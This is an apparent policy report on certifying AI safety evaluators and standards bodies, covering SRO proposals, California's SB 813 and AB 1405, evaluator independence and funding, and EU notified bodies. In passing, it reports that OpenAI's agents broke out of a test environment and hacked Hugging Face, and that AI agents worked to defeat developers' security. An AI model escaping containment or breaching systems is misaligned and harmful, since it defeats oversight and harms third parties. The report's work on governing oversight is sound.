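In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) suggests a different kind of competition, in which private bodies specialize by risk and each answers to an agency that already knows the subject. A body for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, for example. Frazier accepts that developers might shop for the most lenient body, so he would have CAISI set a minimum standard for all of them. This would limit the race to the bottom, but it would leave CAISI with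 the hardest part of the drafting. If the minimum for the pathogen test is weak, competition above it may not help much.

### Testing by the government itself

A public agency could instead run the tests and decide whether a developer may release a model. Khan describes Anthropic's June framework as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

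Anthropic's later proposals rely more on private evaluators. In October its representatives showed lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model was about to cause a disaster, defined in the draft as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation in which government agencies or licensed third parties would do the mandatory testing.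 Anthropic has consistently supported a government power to stop dangerous models, but its position has varied much more on who runs the tests and how hard the power would be to use.

A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler is a clearer example of public testing. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review the model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

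OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, has the same escape clause. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. Khan points out that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up. An administration that disliked the requirement could weaken it without changing the law, by leaving posts at CAISI empty.

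A government that runs the tests still needs someone to write them. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal to have NIST write the tests and have both government and independent experts run them. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it measures. Khan calls this a choice to close the government's knowledge gap quickly, and notes that the government could acquire that knowledge and evaluate models on its own.

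### Speed and expertise

Supporters of an SRO say it could write rules faster than an agency. Evidence from the grid is mixed, since NERC drafted its data center standards quickly but FERC can take more than a year to approve a standard. An AI SRO would also need its supervisor's approval for each binding rule, so a slow supervisor would cancel much of the gain. Competing bodies under Ball's scheme might move faster because they could revise their own methods, but only after the government had set up a licensing system.

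David Sacks, a former White House AI official who still advises President Trump, thinks any of these designs would be slow if it required testing before release. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he calls the FINRA idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He compares it with drug and aircraft approvals that take years. Hassabis proposed reviews of up to 30 days and Gottheimer at most 60, so reviews would take that long only if they badly overran these limits. Deadlines like Gottheimer's prevent overruns but let untested models through.

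The argument that a private body would have more expertise rests largely on pay. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much, collect fees from the industry and skip the usual rulemaking steps, but he argues that Congress doesn't do this for agencies and has repeatedly given self-regulatory organizations (SROs) the same freedoms. That is a fair description of how Congress tends to act, though the record is more mixed than he suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own pay and is funded by fees from banks, although its examiners earn far less than $1 million.

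The government has its own advantages, especially in testing for weapons risks. It holds classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, and its staff can get security clearances more easily. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the clearances and the capacity to replace a government review. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that tests of frontier models would inevitably produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA inspection has ever done. A private body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

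These points apply mainly to running tests. A specialist doesn't need a security clearance to decide how many people a biology trial should recruit or how a developer should report uncertainty, though someone who sets the threshold at which a result counts as dangerous might well need one.

### Capture in an industry of about five firms

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, as Joseph Hoefer notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), while an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) might begin with a handful. Few of FINRA's members could do it much damage by withdrawing their help. If an AI SRO had five members, each could supply a good share of its money and technical staff, and it would struggle to write a test without the cooperation of the companies it was testing.

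Thomas relies partly on a board with an independent majority and partly on rivalry. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so he expects that at least one frontier firm will always want it enforced against the rest. This seems right for a rule that one company has already met. It works less well for a rule that would delay all five companies, such as a much larger biology trial before each release, because they would all save money if the SRO never wrote it.

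The small number of firms also removes one of the best reasons to have an SRO. The SEC would need an enormous staff to inspect 3,200 brokerages by itself, but one public office could handle five AI developers, and CAISI already tests frontier models. Khan suggests that at this scale government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, and more independent. The case for government-run assessment would weaken if dozens of companies came to train dangerous models.

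Public agencies can be captured too. Khan warns that any body that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. This applies equally to agencies and SROs, and CAISI would depend on the labs for access and for knowledge of their newest methods.

An agency also answers to the president. Thomas argues that because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, the board of a private non-profit is more likely to be independent. But under his design, the supervisor could veto new board members, approve the budget and edit the rules, subject to some limits. A president determined to control the SRO would therefore have several ways to do so through the supervisor, though they would be slower and more visible than firing an official.

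The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers could fund shared testing equipment. This would guard against easy tests better than pooled industry funding, because developers would have no financial leverage over the people who set the standards. But it gives up the steady industry income that makes a self-regulatory organization attractive, so the standard-setters would need lasting government or philanthropic funding.

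On these arguments, a private body is more useful for writing standards than for testing models. It can hire specialists and revise standards quickly, and a public office can check them before they become binding. The case for letting a private body do the testing as well is much weaker while there are about five companies to test.

### Critics of self-regulation

Frazier worries most that a private regulator would gradually become a federal one, as happened with the stock exchanges. In 1934 Congress left the exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, a chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short of what the markets needed, Congress gave the SEC much more power to alter the exchanges' rules and impose its own. Frazier describes this as a move from holding power in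 reserve to direct involvement.

Frazier thinks the same would happen to an AI SRO, because if developers needed its approval to deploy a model, a refusal could cost them billions of dollars. Courts and Congress would demand appeals and close supervision, partly for constitutional reasons, and each would reduce the speed that justified using a private body. He would therefore leave research, standard-setting and testing to private bodies, but reserve sanctions and suspensions for a federal agency or let them take effect only after an agency had reviewed them.

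The history supports him on the drift, but it is less clear that the drift was a failure. He accepts that some of it was justified, and FINRA still does much of the daily work. If Congress had to strengthen supervision because self-regulation fell short, an AI regime could reasonably start with strong supervision rather than add it forty years later. Thomas's design does this, so it would begin closer to the SEC of 1975 than to the SEC of 1934. Its supporters should expect it to move more slowly than the word "self-regulatory" implies. Sacks makes a similar point more harshly, calling the "self" in the name a "fig leaf" for a new government regulator.

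Other critics think a self-regulatory organization would be too weak. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under SEC oversight. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but not a substitute for one. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it.

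Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would cover safety testing along with competition and data protection. They are right that Congress has given an AI SRO no comparable body of law to enforce. An SRO may be able to work without one, judging by the electric grid, where NERC enforces mainly the standards it wrote itself, under one fairly short section of a statute. But Congress had to pass that section, which also gave FERC the power to penalize companies directly. An industry body created without such a law would have to rely on its members to comply voluntarily.

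### The federal proposal in December 2026

The Bessent proposal has not become policy. By July it had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, for review. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for developers of the most advanced models, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

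The administration has instead pursued a voluntary accord with six companies, which Trump and their executives signed in September. On December 3, officials met the companies to set deadlines. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord has no common standards body, so each company can largely choose its auditor and the standard the auditor applies.

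Thomas says a full SRO needs a statute, both to make membership compulsory and to protect companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. He thinks the president could start sooner by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed standards CAISI had approved. Hoefer would also start with a voluntary system, and notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. He would have any compulsory regime expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

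The leading bills in Congress mostly take other approaches. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte proposed on July 23 with cosponsors from both parties, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Several other proposals in the law firm's survey would create a new federal AI agency or give NIST the lead on testing.

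Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is already rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump would still have to sign any bill Congress passes, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him.

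## Writing the criteria a body must meet

A legislature certifying an outside body must decide what an applicant has to prove, how long the certificate lasts and what would end it. Congress gave FERC six tests for certifying the electric grid's standards body. California's SB 813 is probably the most detailed such law that any American legislature has enacted for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, after the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in a final vote.

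California's SB 813 only lets the state designate evaluators, and creates no body with the power to set binding standards. But someone certifying a standards body would face most of the same decisions, and several gaps in the bill's text would do more harm if they were repeated in the criteria for such a body.

### What California certifies

According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise. It must know how to assess an AI system's risks and how to identify the metrics and methods for doing so. No developer has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law doesn't by itself make a developer liable. In a lawsuit, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

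The original bill was much more ambitious and would have come close to certifying several competing standards bodies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive official summaries, describes a version in which the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. Each organization would have certified AI models against its own requirements and decertified any that fell short. To apply, an organization would have submitted a plan for reducing certain risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously.

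A later version put a new state commission in charge of designation and let it charge applicants fees. Legislators then dropped the commission. The final law leaves an existing agency to write the criteria, without an appropriation or fees to pay for the work.

The law's definitions also leave some doubt about who can apply. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An organization that only tests the models themselves, for example by running trials of whether they help novices make a pathogen, might not count as an auditor. Under another clause, however, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register, which suggests that legislators meant to include pure testing organizations. The agency should settle this in its rules, since some of the most capable testers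 may do no compliance work.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers the whole auditing market. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the agency, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. To register, auditors must give the state their contact details, any certifications they hold, the laws they audit against, a description of their services and an operating procedure that refers to recognized standards. These are mostly disclosures, so registration will identify the auditors in the market without establishing their quality, which is what designation as an IVO is supposed to do.

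SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028 to write its rules. Governor Newsom shortened that deadline nine days after signing the law. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security. The agency must now publish the application requirements and criteria by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

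### Competence

An organization that wants to become an IVO must submit its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, and documents that let the agency check its claims. It must also submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

When applicants propose their own methods, the agency learns more about them than it would from a list of degrees, and different IVOs can try different approaches while the science is unsettled. But the state could then designate one IVO that tests for material uplift and another that tests the quality of a model's instruction, two measures that gave opposite results for biology in Amazon's study. A developer could hire the IVO whose test it expected to pass and advertise a result from a state-designated organization.

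The agency also has to be able to judge the methods, which is difficult if it relies on outsiders because it lacks expertise. The law requires it to consult and to look at existing standards, which will help. However, the law only requires the agency to "consider" whether an IVO meets the minimum criteria. Congress was stricter with FERC, which can certify a grid standards body only if it finds that the applicant meets the statutory criteria.

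*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an evaluator can apply a method properly from whether the method can support the conclusion. The two are easy to confuse in a competence test. A team could run a 20-person biology trial flawlessly and still learn almost nothing from it. Kalkar and her coauthors work for evaluation organizations, which would gain business from a licensing regime, but here they argue for making it harder to qualify.

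Under the proposal, the regulator would first judge applicants on what it can verify now, which is technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field, and documented quality control. As researchers validate particular methods, the regulator would make using those methods a condition of designation. Each designation would also be limited to a defined category of work, so an independent verification organization (IVO) approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not assess cyberattack capabilities. SB 813 doesn't mention categories, though the agency could probably add them.

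A useful way to test competence comes from forensic laboratories, which give examiners samples whose correct answers the test organizers already know. Where possible, the organizers slip these samples into routine work so that examiners don't know which cases are tests. An AI regulator could similarly give an applicant two models, one of which it knows to have a dangerous capability, and see whether the applicant can tell them apart.

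A standards body needs a somewhat different trial, because its product is a document. The regulator could ask two evaluators, independent of each other, to apply the applicant's draft standard to the same model. If they reached very different results, the draft would be too vague to use for certification. This would be expensive, but the regulator would learn much more from it than from the applicant's account of its own expertise.

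California's government has since proposed taking part of the choice away from evaluators. The executive order called for recommendations from state agencies and outside experts, which were published on November 16 in a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its main proposal, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

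This resembles the regulatory markets that Gillian Hadfield, one of the report's four outside advisers, proposed in 2019. The proposal's effect would depend on how specific the baseline is. If the state required only that a model give novices no "material" help with a pathogen, each IVO would decide what "material" means. If the state set a numerical threshold itself, it would need the expertise it hoped to get from the IVOs.

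Connecticut faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Kalkar and colleagues describe a law passed in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five IVOs for a pilot program and have them assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.

### Independence

SB 813 includes two criteria on independence. An IVO must identify and manage its conflicts of interest. It also must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and that company must not control its conclusions.

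AB 1405 adds more concrete rules for all registered auditors. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. A regulator can check employment dates fairly easily, but it's harder to check whether a conflict has been "managed", because that could mean almost anything.

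A 12-month waiting period is short in such a small field. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and that the two groups often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. They would also bar people from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares. Former employees of AI companies may own a lot of stock, so this rule would matter more than the waiting period for many of them.

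They would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. Separating assessment from advice is not always easy. AB 1405 requires an audit report to include remediation measures for the deficiencies it identifies, so an auditor that returns the next year may have to judge its own suggestions.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as having already met some of its independence and reporting requirements, and the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement for them. This avoids duplicate rules for a profession that has long had its own. But an accounting firm can be independent of a developer without knowing how to run a biology trial, so a regulator should not count credit for one criterion toward another.

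Requiring a standards body to be independent of "the party being assessed" is not enough, because every developer has an interest in the content of a standard, including developers that will never hire the body. The certification rule has to address the influence of the whole industry, as Congress tried to do for the electric grid.

FINRA relies on the composition of its board, which its by-laws have long required to have more public governors than industry governors. The strength of such a rule depends on who counts as public. For AI, a careless definition might include a professor whose research relies on free access to a developer's models. A board majority also has limited influence over details. If industry engineers draft a pathogen test in committee, they will choose the baseline and the sample size, and a board of generalists may not notice how those choices affect the result.

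SB 813 has a related weakness in how the agency writes its own criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the law doesn't require any balance between the two. Consulting the companies makes sense because they know a lot about testing, but they are also the likely customers of the evaluators whose qualifications they will help define. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature, which at least gives outsiders a chance to see what the groups proposed.

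### Paying evaluators

Under SB 813, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, so a developer can't promise a bonus for a clean report.

Even when every contract pays a flat fee, an evaluator can feel pressure to keep the developer happy, because the developer can hire someone else next time. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

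Payment can also take forms other than money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the attack using $400,000 in credits for AI model use, which OpenAI paid for. Such credits would comply with SB 813's ban as long as they didn't depend on the findings. But if an investigator can't afford to finish without the company's help, the company could stop the investigation by withdrawing the credits. The agency could treat this reliance on credits as operational dependence, or require the company to commit the credits irrevocably before the work begins.

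Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from developers altogether. Their system would work as follows:

1. Developers pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their models need. A public body approves the budget.
2. Designated IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
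3. A committee first checks the bids for technical quality, security and expertise, and compares prices only among those that pass. If several IVOs qualify, the committee rotates the work or runs a competition.
4. The developer can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

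The last rule guards against a problem that people tend to overlook. An evaluator paid for each failure it finds would have a reason to exaggerate, and developers could then dismiss its findings. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a reserve fund, so that a regulator that suspected a careless result could pay for a second test, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

The idea of a compulsory fee comes partly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. That precedent supports the fee but not the assignment of evaluators, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

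Their system would remove most of a developer's financial leverage over its evaluator, but it would make the evaluator dependent on the fund. An IVO that gets nearly all its work from one buyer has good reason to please that buyer. Kalkar and colleagues would place the fund's administrator inside the body that designates IVOs, though under separate governance. A government that wanted easy tests could therefore try to influence both designation and funding through that body. Rotation also works poorly if only two or three organizations can run a given test. These problems seem less serious than letting developers choose their evaluators, particularly if the fund publishes its reasons for each assignment.

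California has not gone this far. The November report recommends only that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. It also recommends funding CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would work only if the companies keep paying those fees.

A compulsory levy like the grid's keeps funders from punishing a standards body for a strict standard by withholding money. A ban on results-based pay gives equivalent protection to bodies that run tests, but it would do little for a standards body, because nobody pays it for a particular test result.

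### Openness

The agency must publish its criteria on its website and state prominently that publishing them doesn't endorse any AI system. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, disclose any changes to the information in its application, and describe changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence.

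These reports will help the agency spot a new conflict of interest, but they don't have to include what the IVO found, how many systems it assessed or how often they failed. An earlier version of the bill would have required each IVO to report whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for the risks. That information would have been more useful to a legislature deciding whether to write stricter rules.

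An IVO may also redact its annual report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions in any published version, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. A report on bioweapons tests clearly needs some redactions. But the clause makes no exception for the agency's copy, so the regulator could receive a report with the important parts missing. The November report would instead require IVOs to give state regulators unredacted findings.

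Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the developer and the oversight body receive everything, and that the public receive a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer might withhold data and pass because the evaluator had found nothing wrong.

AB 1405 requires audit reports to describe their limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Compliance is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that the standards are strict enough.

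A standards body should be more open than an evaluator, because its decisions affect everyone. The public needs to see its drafts, the comments on them and its reasons for choosing a threshold. But the body should keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to handle published questions, which would make the scores much less informative.

### Term, renewal and suspension

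Designation under SB 813 has no fixed length, and the law includes no renewal process. An early version of the bill set a three-year term, but this was dropped. The agency could still try to set a renewable term through its criteria, and it has good reason to, because the body would then have to show that it is still fit. Otherwise the agency has to notice a problem, gather the evidence and start a case, which an understaffed agency may put off for years.

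How long a certification should last depends on what it covers. An organization's governance changes slowly, so a three-year term might be reasonable. Its methods go out of date much faster. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories average about two months between model releases, which would mean around 18 releases from one laboratory in three years. A regulator could certify the organization for several years but give each method a much earlier expiry date.

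SB 813 lists six things that the agency must consider in its procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
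- lapses in cybersecurity

The list covers misconduct well but doesn't mention obsolete methods. An honest, careful IVO that kept using a test from two models ago might not clearly fall under any of its six items. A bill in Ohio, HB 628, would make a license revocable if the holder's methods become obsolete. Ohio legislators introduced it in December 2025 and had not passed it by October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

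Cybersecurity appears among the grounds for suspension but not among the minimum criteria for designation. An IVO may hold a developer's secrets and detailed results on weapons. Someone may steal them before the agency learns of a lapse, so the agency should check an IVO's security before designating it.

### Who must use a certified evaluator

The strictness of these criteria matters most when a developer has to use a certified evaluator. California will not require anyone to hire the evaluators it approves, and an auditor that the agency turns down can still register and find clients. In Illinois, SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent", but no agency decides in advance which auditors qualify.

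Two federal proposals would license IVOs and require developers to use them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have the Department of Commerce license IVOs to assess large developers every six months. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards, leaving IVOs less freedom to choose their own tests than they have in California. Neither proposal has become law.

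The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Evaluators need some protection, or a developer could threaten to sue over every unfavorable report. But this immunity would also cover negligence, so someone harmed by a model that an IVO had carelessly passed could not sue the IVO. The public would depend almost entirely on CAISI to keep out or remove careless evaluators.

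The White House accord of September 2026 has the weakest qualification rule of these arrangements. Press accounts of its terms mention no qualifications for a company's external auditor, so a signatory could comply by hiring either a specialist in biological testing or a general accounting firm. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this kind of self-regulation risks devaluing independent verification. If developers can call any paid reviewer an external auditor, a more demanding evaluator will have trouble explaining why it costs more and takes longer.

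### A checklist for the drafter

According to the *Los Angeles Times*, one aim of California's November report is to ensure that auditors carry out accurate risk assessments and not just regulatory theater (*Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). For each criterion, a drafter can ask how a body might meet it and still be unfit.

| Criterion | How a body meets it on paper | How it can fail in practice |
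|---|---|---|
| Competence | Its staff have strong degrees and current certifications. | Nobody on the team has designed a trial with human participants. |
| Methods | It documents a test for every risk on the list. | Nobody has tried the tests on a model whose capabilities are already known. |
| Independence | No one on the team worked for the developer in the past year. | Several of them hope to work there next year. |
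| Board balance | Public members outnumber industry members. | Industry engineers write every draft, and the public members can't tell a weak one from a strong one. |
| Funding | Its fees don't depend on results. | Developers stop hiring it after a bad report, or cut its budget after a strict standard. |
| Openness | It files a full annual report on time. | It redacts the baseline and the threshold. |
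| Term and renewal | It must reapply every three years. | The regulator has no other body to turn to, so it always renews. |
| Suspension | The rules list clear grounds for removal. | Nobody repeats any of its tests, so evidence of those grounds never comes to light. |

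## Dividing the work among regional or specialist bodies

A certified standards body for AI could delegate part of its work, as NERC does with its six regional entities. The best reason to give extra trust to a regional entity that covers a whole interconnection is that most of the people its rules could harm are inside its territory. Harm from AI isn't confined to a territory in this way. If a regional body in Illinois approved a weak pathogen test, a model that passed it could reach users in Texas or Portugal the day it was released.

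A regulator could divide the work by territory, by type of risk, or by the sector that uses the AI system. In each case, it should ask whether a bad rule would mostly affect people within the remit of the body that wrote it.

### States and countries

A state or country clearly fails this test when the rule concerns the model itself. Schwab and colleagues explain that training gives a model its capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. A country that sets a lenient trigger exposes its neighbors about as much as itself.

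A strict rule can also have effects abroad, though researchers disagree about how often. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that developers can comply market by market, because the model stays the same and only the paperwork changes. A developer could give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. They also cite the opposite view, that signatories will follow Europe's Code of Practice everywhere because its safety measures apply to the model and customizing models for each market would cost too much. The first argument seems right for disclosure rules, and the second for most rules that make a developer retrain its model.

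One central body should write the core tests and set the thresholds. States and countries are better placed to inspect offices, interview whistleblowers, collect incident reports and test models in local languages. They could also qualify evaluators, as long as they all used the same criteria.

The central body for American states could be federal, but countries have no equivalent. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the European Union has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States, which hosts most of the companies such a body would need to monitor, opposes international regulation.

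### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has the most developed system for dividing AI oversight by territory. A notified body is an organization that a national authority has approved to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. It is an evaluator, so it applies standards that others have written. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the AI Act as amended in July, sets out the procedure:

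1. Each member state designates a notifying authority, which may not offer assessments or commercial advice itself.
2. An organization applies to the authority in its own country and lists the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body or, failing that, documents that prove its competence.
3. The authority checks the applicant against requirements common to the whole Union. The applicant must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, carry liability insurance, meet cybersecurity requirements, and have enough expertise in-house to judge work it contracts out.
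4. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it isn't.
5. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorization is justified. If nobody does, the body can start work.

The Commission must investigate a designated body if it has reason to doubt the body's competence. It can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the designation, and can do so itself if the member state doesn't act.

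Under this procedure, the other governments effectively presume that an accredited body is fit unless they find a problem and object within two weeks. Two weeks is a short time to examine an unfamiliar organization, and each government may hope that another is doing it.

National governments have been slow to set up the system. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying a Politico report in November, says sixteen governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. Six still hadn't chosen one, and ten had made only provisional decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says national delays and late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into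 regulated products.

Few notified bodies, if any, seem to have obtained a designation for AI by late 2026. The testing company DEKRA announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for three kinds of biometric system (Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*). But accreditation only supports an application for designation, and by mid-October DEKRA had not announced that it had been designated. The British Standards Institution was also seeking designation, and was running its own biometric assessment as a pilot in the meantime (Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

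As a stopgap, the July amendments allow organizations already approved to assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in those products for 18 months, if their existing approval covered independence and competence. They must apply for an AI designation by January 28, 2028. Capacity may still be short. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports a warning from the association of medical-device notified bodies that too few organizations could review AI devices. The association represents the bodies that would get the work, but designation has been slow since then, which supports its warning.

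In the European Union, the Commission, rather than the member states, has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The amendments also give its AI Office oversight of most systems that developers build on their own models. If one of those systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it, rather than a notified body. The AI Office can also run evaluations, require corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). This is the right division if a model's risks cross borders, but it gives one office a lot of work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the office's evaluation unit in July.

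### Illinois, New York and California

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers without a central body to coordinate them. California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary of a blog post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes both as transparency laws and treats independent audits as the main feature that sets Illinois apart, which implies that New York will not require an outside auditor.

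Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. It also regulates the auditor's access to the company, how long the company keeps the results, and what it publishes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. As in California, an audit can confirm that a company followed its own safety framework without showing that the framework is strict enough. Virginia may soon qualify evaluators too, because a law passed this year directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for them.

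The Transparency Coalition's article mentions no rule that would make one state accept another's audit. A developer could probably reuse much of its evidence in several states, because the laws in California and Illinois both start from the framework the developer publishes. The auditor would still have to write a report that met each state's terms, and Illinois would have to decide whether an evaluator California had designated was "competent" under Illinois law. Without an agreement between the states, a developer might pay for the same work twice.

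A federal law could settle this by overriding, or preempting, the state laws. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June, would block state laws on AI model development for three years but apparently leave states free to regulate how people use the models. The duties in Illinois and New York mostly concern development, so the draft would probably suspend them. The draft would also create federal licenses for evaluators, so whether one state's audit counts in another would no longer matter. State attorneys general could still obtain audit reports on request, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

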